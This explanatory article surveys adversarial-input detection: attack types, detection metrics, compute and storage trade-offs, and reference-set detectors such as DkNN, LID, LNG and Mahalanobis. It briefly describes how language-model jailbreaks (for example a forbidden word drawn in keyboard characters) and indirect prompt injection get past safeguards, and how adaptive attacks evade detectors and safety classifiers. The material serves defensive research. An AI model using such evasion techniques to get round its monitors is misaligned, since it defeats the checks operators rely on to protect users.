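# Detecting adversarial inputs without reserving extra compute or storing labelled samples

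## What is an adversarial input, and how is a detector judged?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or composed to make a machine-learning model err or misbehave. It may be a photograph with faint noise added so that an image classifier names the wrong object, or a prompt worded so that a chatbot gives instructions it should refuse. A benign input is an ordinary one with no hostile intent. A detector is a procedure that tries to tell the two apart before anyone uses the model's answer. It gives each input a score and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Many detectors compute the score by comparing the input with a stored collection of samples, called a reference set, or by running a model extra times, while others try to avoid both.

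Adversarial inputs are an older problem than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the early known cases to 1988 and 2004. In the 2004 work, researchers showed that adversarial inputs could fool simple spam filters. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to generate them against neural networks.

### Small changes to an image

An image classifier passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and the last layer produces a score for each possible class, such as "cat" or "truck". The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The list of numbers that represents the image at a given layer is called an embedding. Researchers also call it an "activation", "feature" or "representation", as Wu, Wei and colleagues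 (2023) note in their survey of defences.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. Given an image that the classifier labels correctly, an altered copy is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it a different class, it lies within a fixed distance of the original, and it is still a valid image. The fixed distance is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm), which limits how far each value may move but not how many values may move.

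A budget of 8/255 is very common. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models commonly rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 steps. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the altered values must stay between 0 and 255, so values near either end have less room to move.

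This limit is a research convention. It keeps the picture looking the same to a person, so the new answer is clearly a mistake, and it lets researchers compare defences on the same test. Real attackers don't have to respect it. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used optimisation.

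### A worked example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear model can be vulnerable to such small changes. For example, an invented classifier with four inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the sum is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The attacker can change each input by 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. To lower the sum, the attacker reduces every input with a positive weight and increases every input with a negative one.

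| Input | Weight | Original value | Contribution | Altered value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.60 | −1.20 | 0.63 | −1.26 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| Sum | | | **0.20 (cat)** | | **−0.10 (dog)** |

No input changed by more than 0.03, but the sum changed by 0.30 because every change pushed it in the same direction. Changes of the same size chosen without regard to their effect on the sum tend to offset one another. For example, raising all four inputs by 0.03 shifts the sum by only 0.12, and the answer stays "cat".

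The effect grows with the number of inputs. The attacker can move the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. In the table, that is 0.03 × 2.5 × 4 = 0.30. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with the same average weight, changing each value by 0.03 could move the sum by about 230.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. They tried it on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable to people, and one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. NIST mentions another explanation for such errors, which is that models rely on patterns in images that predict the class but mean nothing to people.

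### Prompts to a language model

The best-known adversarial input for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content. In an example from NIST, the attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot supplies information it would have refused to give if the word had been typed normally. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who need not be the user plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read.

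The idea of a budget does not carry over well to language model prompts, as *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains. An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to an original image, since replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. A harmful reply is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so there is no original to measure from, and the attacker may use role-play, strings of gibberish or very long inputs. Success is also harder to define, because a person, or often another language model, has to judge whether a reply is harmful, whereas a wrong class label is easy to count. Detection rates for prompts therefore depend much more than those for images on which examples the testers collected and how they labelled them.

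### The standard attacks and datasets

Five attacks recur in tests of image detectors:

- **FGSM** (fast gradient sign method), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is a quick one-step test and a fairly weak one.
- **PGD** (projected gradient descent) is a stronger test that takes many steps. Croce and Hein called it the most popular way to test robustness.
- **Carlini–Wagner**, or CW, is an optimisation attack that looks for a change both small and effective.
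- **AutoAttack** is Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, which they proposed as the minimum test for any new defence.
- **Square** is a black-box test, meaning that it uses only the model's outputs and nothing from inside. It is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and all but two were less robust than originally reported. For 13 of them the drop was more than 10%. The attack budget matters too, and it can vary within one paper. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), which presents a detector that needs only benign data, follows earlier work in using 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD in its main comparisons, and 8/255 for the other three attacks. On the 0–255 pixel scale, these budgets are about 13, 5 and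 8. Elsewhere the paper uses 8/255 for FGSM and PGD, so two of its PGD figures may come from different tests.

The images mostly come from three public collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. ImageNet has many more images, and they are bigger, so researchers usually use it to check whether a method still works at scale.

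### Detection and the alternatives

Yun and colleagues sort defences into three families. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the model's training data. It is among the strongest defences in practice, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. Input purification tries to remove the noise from each input before the model processes it. This leaves the model unchanged and still gives the user an answer, but attackers who know about the purification step can often defeat it.

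Detection leaves the model unchanged, and the operator can adjust the detector's sensitivity. However, a flagged input normally gets no answer, and some flagged inputs will be benign. An operator can combine families of defence, for instance by putting a detector in front of an adversarially trained model.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The table below shows ten invented inputs, with scores from two invented detectors.

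| Input | Kind | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | benign | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | benign | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | benign | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | benign | 50 | 95 |
| 6 | adversarial | 10 | 50 |
| 7 | adversarial | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | adversarial | 70 | 70 |
| 9 | adversarial | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | adversarial | 90 | 90 |

Suppose the threshold is 45. Detector A flags one of the five benign inputs, number 5, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. It flags four of the five adversarial inputs, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 80%. Detector B also flags one benign input, but it flags all five adversarial inputs, so it looks better.

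If the operator will not accept any false alarms, Detector A can use a threshold of 55 and still catch four attacks. Detector B would catch none, because it scores input 5 higher than any attack, so a threshold high enough to let that input through also lets every attack through.

AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Five adversarial and five benign inputs make 25 pairs to compare. With Detector A, four adversarial inputs outscore all five benign inputs and the fifth outscores none, which makes 20 pairs out of 25. With Detector B, each of the five adversarial inputs outscores four benign inputs, which also makes 20, so both detectors have an AUC of 80%.

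With five benign inputs, the FPR can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so the comparison at 1% FPR assumes the same proportions among many thousands of inputs. At that rate, Detector A catches 80% of attacks, while Detector B catches none because it scores a fifth of benign inputs above every attack.

Operators usually care about low false positive rates (FPRs) because attacks are rare. If a service receives a million inputs a day and 100 of them are adversarial, a 1% FPR means about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 detected attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing AUC only up to an FPR that people can handle, and reporting false alarms in relation to how common benign inputs are. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises the same concern about ordinary AUC.

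The obvious remedy is to report the TPR at one fixed FPR, but that figure can be noisy. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which deals with hostile prompts, therefore uses a version of AUC that covers only FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. A detector's TPR can change a lot over this range. When Yun and colleagues tested their detector on FGSM at 8/255, it caught 95.42% of attacks at 10% FPR, 86.79% at 5% and 57.67% at 1%.

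### Judging the model and the detector together

A missed attack does no harm if the classifier gets the input right anyway. System robust accuracy is therefore the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets right or the detector flags. Yun and colleagues measured it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 92.49% of clean images right but none of the images attacked with PGD at 8/255. With their detector set to 5% FPR, system robust accuracy under PGD rose to 99.27%. Under FGSM, the classifier alone still got 25.75% of attacked images right and the detector caught 84.84%. Some images were in both groups, and system robust accuracy was 90.80%.

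Robust accuracy is easy to inflate, because a detector that flags every input scores 100%. It should be reported with the FPR or, better, with the share of benign inputs that the classifier gets right and the detector lets through. In the PGD test, raising the FPR from 5% to 50% increased robust accuracy slightly, to 99.95%, but reduced the benign share from 88.70% to 48.70%.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) sets a stricter standard. Under this standard, a system is robust on an image only if it accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and also rejects or correctly labels every possible altered version within the budget. Experiments test only some of those versions, so measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit that a stronger attack may lower.

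### What the attacker knows

Every one of these figures also depends on how much the attacker knows, and three levels are enough for most purposes:

- The attacker knows nothing about the inside of either the classifier or the detector, and can only send inputs and look at the outputs.
- The attacker knows the classifier in full but is unaware of the detector. Most published detection scores come from this setting.
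- The attacker knows both and designs the input to fool the classifier and slip past the detector. This is an adaptive attack.

Papers use different names for these levels. Yun and colleagues call an attacker who knows only the classifier a "limited knowledge" adversary. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) calls the same attacker "zero knowledge" and keeps "limited knowledge" for one who knows the type of detector but not its details. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses the labels in much the same way and credits the scheme to a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, after whom the CW attack is named. According to NIST, Carlini and Wagner also showed how to get past ten published detection methods.

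## Why would an operator want a detector that stores no samples and needs no spare compute?

A detector costs its operator something before launch and something more with each request. Words such as "lightweight" and "data-free" can hide much of that cost, because they run together five separate demands:

- adversarial examples for fitting the detector
- benign data for fitting it, or for calibration, which means choosing the threshold from the scores of benign inputs
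- stored samples that the detector consults for every new input
- extra passes through the model for every input, whether forward passes or backward ones, which work out how a change to the input would alter the output
- a second model or dedicated hardware

Yun and colleagues compared image detectors on most of these points. Gao, Dou and colleagues did the same for text classifiers in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023). The table draws on both and adds designs for language models and small devices.

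| Family of detectors | Adversarial examples for fitting | Benign data | Samples consulted for each input | Extra passes | Second model or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour search in a reference set | In some designs | Yes | Yes | No | In some designs |
| Consistency between a network's layers | No | Yes | No | No | Small add-on networks |
| Stability under altered copies of the input | No | Yes | No | A few | No |
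| Comparison through an outside encoder | No | Yes | No | Many | Yes |
| Universal perturbation | No | Unrelated text will do | No | One | No |
| Probe on a language model's embeddings | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separate guard model | Usually | Usually | No | No | Yes |
| Power measurement | No | Yes | No | No | Measuring hardware |

An outside encoder is a separately trained network that turns images into embeddings. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that causes a model to make errors on most inputs. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that takes as input embeddings the language model has already computed. A guard model is a separate model that takes the prompt, the reply or both as input.

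Every detector in the table requires something, and avoiding one requirement usually means accepting another. A probe needs no extra pass, but somebody has to collect labelled examples of hostile prompts. UAPAD, the text detector by Gao and colleagues, needs none of the model's own training data, but it runs the model twice. A detector that stores no samples can also need more compute than one that does. The detector by Yun and colleagues, which stores none, combines layer consistency with a few altered copies of the input. Its add-on parts have 2.59 million parameters, about one and a half times as many as the small classifier they guard. In the same comparison, it used 0.491 billion arithmetic operations, while LNG, which builds a graph of stored neighbours, used 0.286 billion.

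DkNN and kNN, two detectors that look up an input's nearest stored neighbours, may not need adversarial training data, although Yun and colleagues list them as needing it. In the researchers' own CIFAR-10 tests, both detectors scored exactly the same on seen and unseen attacks, as one would expect if they had been fitted without any attacks. By contrast, LNG and LID, which also use neighbours, did better on attacks included in the fitting data.

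### Most of these detectors still need data

Most detectors that store no samples still use benign data once, and keep only what they extracted from it, such as network weights, averages or a list of scores. Yun and colleagues divide their benign images into three sets, using one to train the add-on parts, another to produce a list of typical scores, and the last to set the threshold. The operator can then delete the images, but must be able to get fresh benign data if the classifier, the way the system prepares images, or the population of users changes.

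Probes need more data than UAPAD does. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about making biological weapons. UAPAD needs only some text to compute its universal perturbation, and Gao and colleagues used a public dataset unrelated to the task.

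### What reserving compute means

Reserved compute is capacity that the operator keeps ready so that the detector can run at peak load. For example, a hypothetical service receives 2,000 requests a second at its peak. Each machine handles one request at a time and takes 50 milliseconds, or 20 requests a second, so the service needs 100 machines. A probe with an occasional second check typically adds 1% to the work of each request. Running the model once more adds 100%, and running it on five altered copies of the input adds 500%.

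| Added work | Machines needed at peak | Time per request, one step after another | Wait after a minute at peak with only 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 ms | None |
| 1% | 101 | 50.5 ms | 0.6 s |
| 100% | 200 | 100 ms | 60 s |
| 500% | 600 | 300 ms | 300 s |

The last column shows why the extra machines have to be ready in advance. With 100% more work, 100 machines can finish only 1,000 requests a second while 2,000 arrive. After a minute, 60,000 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait a minute. In practice, operators keep some spare capacity, which could absorb 1% more work but hardly 100% more. If traffic averages half its peak, half of the machines they add sit idle on average.

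Running the extra passes in parallel on other machines brings the time per request back to about 50 milliseconds, but it doesn't reduce the number of machines needed. Claims that a detector adds no time often depend on running passes in parallel. Gao and colleagues measured 3.58 seconds of GPU time for 1,500 samples with UAPAD and 3.42 seconds for ordinary predictions, and explain that the two runs can happen at the same time. This works if the processor has spare capacity, but if it is already full of other users' requests, the second run displaces one of them.

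### What the laboratories report

The best evidence that these overheads matter comes from companies that run large language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic described separate models that screen what users send to its chatbot Claude and what Claude replies. It reported that they added 23.7% to compute and presented the system as practically viable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote that the compute overhead and extra refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of that system.

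Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the need to limit compute shaped the system's design. Reading each prompt and reply together, instead of separately, halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but it used 50% more compute than the old system. The team then turned to a cascade, in which a lightweight check screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. In the final version, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second model. The overhead is 3.5% of the old system's, or roughly 1% of compute on the traffic of one of Anthropic's larger models. During a month's trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

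Google's reasoning is similar. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Their probes had a lower error rate than the language models tested as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

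However, a cascade uses little compute only on average. In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate this average as the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of inputs that reach it. For illustration, they assume 0.1% for a probe and 25% for a large separate classifier. With 5.5% of inputs reaching the second stage, the total is about 1.5%. They count only harmless inputs because they assume harmful ones are a negligible share of traffic. If a flood of suspicious prompts pushed the share reaching the second stage to 50%, the total would be 12.6%, and an operator who had reserved only enough compute for the average would run short during the attack.

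OpenAI is a partial counterexample. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that in some launches up to 16% of total compute went to models that reason about whether content breaks a written policy. So a large operator will set aside compute when it thinks the risk is high enough. Even so, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the reasoning models review, and sometimes runs the review in the background so that the user doesn't wait.

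A detector that must block an input before it has any effect cannot use that last option. For example, Uber's guardrail for its customer-facing AI agents, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), checks each request before it reaches the agent and each reply before it reaches the user, so the user has to wait through any delay. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives under 50 milliseconds as a typical limit for such checks.

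A small guard model can come close to that without special hardware. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a model with 142 million parameters took a median of 39 milliseconds on a single processor core, but about 72 milliseconds for the slowest 5% of inputs, so it would usually meet the limit. That model checks data that an agent fetches from other software, where users notice delay less. In batches, it processed about 50 inputs a second per core, so the invented service would need 40 extra cores to keep up. The guard models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the same comparison needed a GPU.

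This evidence supports saving compute. It offers much less support for avoiding stored samples, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* and Kramár and colleagues compare probes with other models, not with reference sets.

### Reasons not to keep samples

One reason to want a detector that stores no samples is that the data may not be available where the detector has to run. Gao and colleagues point out that some companies release a trained model without the customer data behind it, for privacy and security reasons, and that some datasets are too large to copy and process on every platform. This matters most to outsiders who add a detector to someone else's model, because a developer who still has the data can fit a detector in-house and ship only its weights. Even an outsider can gather benign inputs once the service is running, which is much easier than gathering attacks.

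Upkeep is another reason. A set of known attacks goes out of date, and someone has to find, label and add new ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that a fixed jailbreak detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. That detector was a trained classifier with no reference set, so the result shows that attacks change, but not that stored samples age worse than trained weights. An operator who fits a detector on benign data alone doesn't have to keep collecting new attacks, but benign inputs change too. Pal and colleagues describe having to update the guardrail's description of legitimate requests whenever the agent gains new tools or abilities.

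Stored embeddings work only with the network that produced them, so an operator who replaces the model has to recompute them all, and must have kept the original samples to do it. A new model also generally requires retraining a probe on the labelled data, since developers train a probe once for each model, task and numerical precision, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). The operator can keep that data in one secure place, though, away from the machines that serve users.

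Stored samples can also leak. They may include real customers' photographs or messages, and anyone who copies the detector copies those too. Keeping only weights or averages reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists known attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's outputs or test whether a given record was in the training data.

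A stored sample set can also be tampered with. An attacker who can add entries marked "benign" could place them close to a planned attack, and the detector would then let it through. Someone with full access to the system could simply raise the threshold instead, so storing samples adds a risk mainly when the set grows automatically from live traffic. Kakkad and colleagues describe a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that retrained on users' messages and turned aggressive within 24 hours. The arguments about leakage and tampering are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements. Gao and colleagues, for instance, raise privacy as a concern but don't test how much a detector would reveal.

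The last reason to want such a detector is that some models are closed, but this reason is weaker than it seems. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, consider a manufacturer that buys a compiled program containing a neural network, for example for the camera of a driver-assistance system. The licence gives the buyer no access to the network's embeddings, so the buyer cannot compare them with stored ones. The buyer also cannot attach a probe or check consistency between layers, because a closed model rules out any detector that needs the network's internals, whether or not it stores samples. Paul and Zuzak avoid this problem by measuring the chip's power use. A reference set of raw inputs, or of embeddings from an outside encoder, would also work with a closed model, at least in principle.

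### The case for keeping them

When analysts discover a new attack, they can add examples of it to a reference set and catch close variants the same day without retraining, which is a large practical advantage. They should still recheck the threshold, since new entries may lie near some benign inputs and raise those inputs' scores.

Yun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that LNG detects an attack much better when its fitting data include examples of that attack. Its AUC on PGD was 63.14% without PGD in the fitting data and 91.39% with it. On AutoAttack, the figures were 58.47% and 84.03%. These gains come from retraining LNG's network on its neighbour graphs as well as from the stored examples, so adding examples without retraining might achieve less.

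Operators value quick updates. OpenAI says that its in-house reasoning model lets it change a safety policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, and that ordinary classifiers need thousands of labelled examples. It makes these changes by rewriting the policy text, but this approach uses more compute. Looking up stored examples could give some of the same flexibility with less compute. Pal and colleagues at Uber considered this as one of four designs for checking requests, in which each request is compared with stored examples of what to allow and what to block.

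Stored neighbours can also help a person understand an alarm, which a score such as 0.93 does not explain on its own. *COGNIT-Guard* describes legitimate legal questions that contain alarming words, such as one asking whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime. A model with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 such questions. If a detector with a reference set had raised those alarms, a reviewer could look up the stored prompts closest to each question, see that they shared only a few words with it, and add the question to the benign examples.

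This helps less with images. The nearest neighbours of a photograph with faint adversarial noise may be other photographs of cats and trucks. A reviewer can see from them what the detector matched, but not what is wrong with the photograph.

### How much operators care

There is little evidence about organisations other than the big laboratories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, all of which called the security of their AI systems important. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to adversarial attacks. One respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. Some defence against such attacks came up in eight of the fifteen interviews in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), often as an ordinary part of the data pipeline that nobody thought of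 as security. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that the number of defences in an organisation depended on whether it had encountered threats or expected to become a target.

Those studies predate most of today's language-model products. The survey by Kakkad and colleagues appeared in 2026 but covers only 12 professionals, some of whom were recruited at a conference in 2023. Participants with education or work experience in security tended to be more concerned about attacks. A background in machine learning had no clear link to concern, but with 12 people only a very strong link would be detectable.

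These surveys mostly cover whether organisations worry about attacks and defend against them, so they offer little help in choosing between a stored set and a second model. If they are any guide, many operators would have nobody to maintain a collection of attack examples. That is a reason to prefer a detector with few demands, but it is inferred from staffing rather than stated by operators.

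## How do detectors that keep reference sets work, and what do they cost?

Nearly every detector of this kind relies on the same idea. An attack barely changes an image's pixels but changes the classifier's answer, so at some layer the image's embedding must leave the region where its true class normally lies. It may land where benign embeddings are rare, or among neighbours with conflicting labels. A detector can check for either if it has a record of where benign embeddings lie.

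In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2022) reviewed eight detectors and found that most rely on the assumption that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images and that attacks fall outside it. In their tests, the detectors at first did better as attacks grew stronger, because slightly altered images landed in empty regions. The assumption failed with larger changes, which moved images well inside the wrong class, where the detectors could no longer tell them from its real members.

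### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel introduced deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) in 2018. Before launch, the operator runs labelled training images through the classifier and stores each image's label and its embedding at every layer. For each new input, DkNN takes four steps:

1. It runs the input through the classifier once and keeps the embedding from each layer.
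2. At each layer, it finds the k stored embeddings closest to the input's.
3. It counts how many of these neighbours have a different label from the predicted one.
4. It adds up the counts and compares the total with the totals for held-out benign images.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that the classifier answers "cat". With three layers and k = 5, the invented counts might look like this:

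| Layer | Labels of the five nearest neighbours | Disagree with "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 dogs | 5 |
| Middle | 4 dogs, 1 cat | 4 |
| Last | 1 dog, 4 cats | 1 |
| Total | | 10 of 15 |

The last layer alone would look normal because the attack has changed the image's representation by then, but in earlier layers the image is still among dogs. If only 8 of 1,000 held-out benign images had 10 or more disagreements, an operator who accepts a 1% FPR would flag this image. The comparison is needed because benign images also have some disagreements, since neighbours in early layers often share colours and textures rather than a class.

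Crecchi and colleagues list DkNN among the detectors that need no adversarial examples, as its test scores also suggest.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) ignores the neighbours' labels and uses only their distances. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of points within it. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in a space of m dimensions it grows by a factor of 2 to the power m. The distances to an input's neighbours therefore give an estimate of how many dimensions the data seem to have around it. With r₁ to rₖ as the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is:

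LID = −1 ÷ [the average of ln(rᵢ ÷ rₖ) over the k neighbours]

Here are two cases with k = 3:

| Distances | ln(rᵢ ÷ rₖ) | Average | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, 0 | −0.693 | 1.44 |
| 3, 3.5, 4 | −0.288, −0.134, 0 | −0.140 | 7.1 |

The first input has one close neighbour and others progressively further away, as a point inside a cluster often does. The second is about equally far from all three, which is more typical of a point outside the cluster. Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves LID unchanged, so LID measures the relative spread of the distances, not how far away the input is. Three neighbours give a very noisy estimate, so a real detector would use more.

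In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed using LID to detect adversarial inputs. They computed it at each layer and trained a small classifier on the values. LID does better on attacks seen in training because the classifier learned from both benign and adversarial examples. To reduce computation, they searched for neighbours in a small random batch of benign images instead of the whole training set.

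### The latent neighbourhood graph

The latent neighbourhood graph (LNG), which Abusnaina and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores adversarial samples as well as benign ones. It retrieves stored samples near the input and builds a graph with samples as nodes and links whose strength depends on distance. A graph attention network, which updates each node using a weighted average of the nodes linked to it, then uses the whole graph to classify the input as benign or adversarial. Training jointly adjusts the network's weights and the rule for drawing links.

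DkNN reduces a neighbourhood to one count and LID reduces it to one number per layer. LNG keeps more of the structure, such as whether the input's adversarial neighbours are also close to each other, but the operator needs adversarial examples both to fill the reference set and to train the network.

### Averages in place of samples

An operator can also summarise the benign data and discard the samples. The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the average embedding of each class and one covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies and how it varies with the others. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, give the distance from an embedding f to a class with average μ and covariance matrix Σ as:

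(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The detector computes this for every class and uses the smallest result as its score. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where benign embeddings vary little. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers that vary independently around an average of zero, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input at (2, 0) scores 2² ÷ 4 = 1, while an input at (0, 2) scores 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16, although both are a distance of 2 from the average.

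For ten classes and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the averages take 10,240 values and the matrix takes about 1.05 million. Together they take about as much storage as 1,000 embeddings, whether the operator computed them from a thousand images or a million.

The method works best when the embeddings of each class form a single oval cluster and those of attacked images fall outside every cluster. Kaul and colleagues tested the detector on two sets of small greyscale images, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters, and it performed close to chance on most attacks. They found that clean and attacked images in these sets had similar embeddings, so the distances for the two overlapped.

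### Fewer stored prototypes

FADER, Crecchi and colleagues' method, reduces the number of stored samples, though not to one average per class. It speeds up detectors built on support vector machines (SVMs). These classifiers keep some of their training samples, called support vectors, and compare each new input with all of them. Each comparison contributes a term of the form exp(−γ × distance²), which is 1 when the input coincides with the support vector and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. An input far from all the support vectors gets a low score for every class, so the detector rejects it.

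The number of support vectors tends to grow with the training set. FADER replaces them with a fixed number of centres, each with its own γ, and optimises the centres' positions during training.

| Dataset and layers checked | Samples or centres stored | Memory | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), one layer | 736 → 10 | 188 KB → 3 KB | 98.4% → 98.5% |
| MNIST, three layers | 11,527 → 560 | 43 MB → 4 MB | 96.1% → 98.9% |
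| CIFAR-10, one layer | 5,257 → 100 | 22 MB → 410 KB | 91.5% → 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, three layers | 25,555 → 1,000 | 311 MB → 22 MB | 91.3% → 89.2% |

Crecchi and colleagues found that the smaller versions resisted attacks about as well as the originals. The speedup was much more modest, at most 3.46 times on CIFAR-10, probably partly because the classifier's own forward pass takes as long as before.

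Storage also depends on which layers the detector checks. In the three-layer CIFAR-10 detector, a single layer with 4,096 numbers per embedding took up about three quarters of the original 311 MB. The last layer checked has 512 numbers per embedding and took up 22 MB.

FADER's centres need not match any real image, so an operator who switches to them loses quick updates, and a reviewer can no longer trace alarms to stored examples. The reductions also apply to SVM-based detectors, but DkNN needs the labels of real neighbours and LNG needs real samples as nodes, so their reference sets may not shrink as much.

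### Learning from a handful of attacks

Collecting adversarial samples can take more work than storing them, and some researchers have tried to use very few. In a 2021 paper, Moayeri and Feizi passed images through an encoder trained on unlabelled images, then fitted a linear classifier to separate clean embeddings from attacked ones. With just five pairs of clean and attacked photographs of house numbers, the classifier was over 85% accurate on PGD attacks. Once it is fitted, only its weights are needed, so the operator can delete the ten images. But every input must then go through the encoder, which is a second model.

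MetaAdvDet, from 2019, trains on many small detection tasks, each with a few labelled examples, so that it can adapt to a new attack using only a few more examples. When Kaul and colleagues ran it with one labelled example on 13 CIFAR-10 attacks, its accuracy was between 41% and 52%, no better than guessing. They tested a competitor's method at a single setting, and more examples might have helped.

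### Comparing neighbourhoods in two spaces

Kaul and colleagues at Fujitsu designed the most elaborate recent detector. It places each image in two spaces and checks whether the image has matching neighbourhoods in both. One space is the classifier's embedding, and the other consists of the image's pixel values after an unusual kind of rounding.

To round a value between 0 and 1, the detector multiplies it by a power of ten, drops the fraction and moves to the next prime number below or above. A secret bit, fixed in advance for each position in the image, determines the direction. With a multiplier of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. A change from 0.38 to 0.385 has no effect, since 38.5 also becomes 38. The detector relies on an attack moving the image far in the embedding space but hardly at all in the space of rounded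 values.

The detector then finds the image's eight nearest neighbours in each space and compares the two groups using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. This measure matches points between the groups and calculates how much the distances within one group differ from the corresponding distances within the other. It needs no shared coordinates, so it can compare embeddings with pixels. The detector makes the same comparison for the groups' class labels, measures how much the mix of labels differs, and repeats all three steps with the three nearest precomputed cluster centres. An SVM uses the resulting six numbers to classify the image as adversarial or benign. The operator needs both adversarial and benign examples to train the SVM, and stored samples for every check.

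In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 attacks. It was 85.7% accurate on the other, Gaussian blur, which distorts both spaces in similar ways. After fitting on FGSM and PGD alone, it was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four attacks it had not seen.

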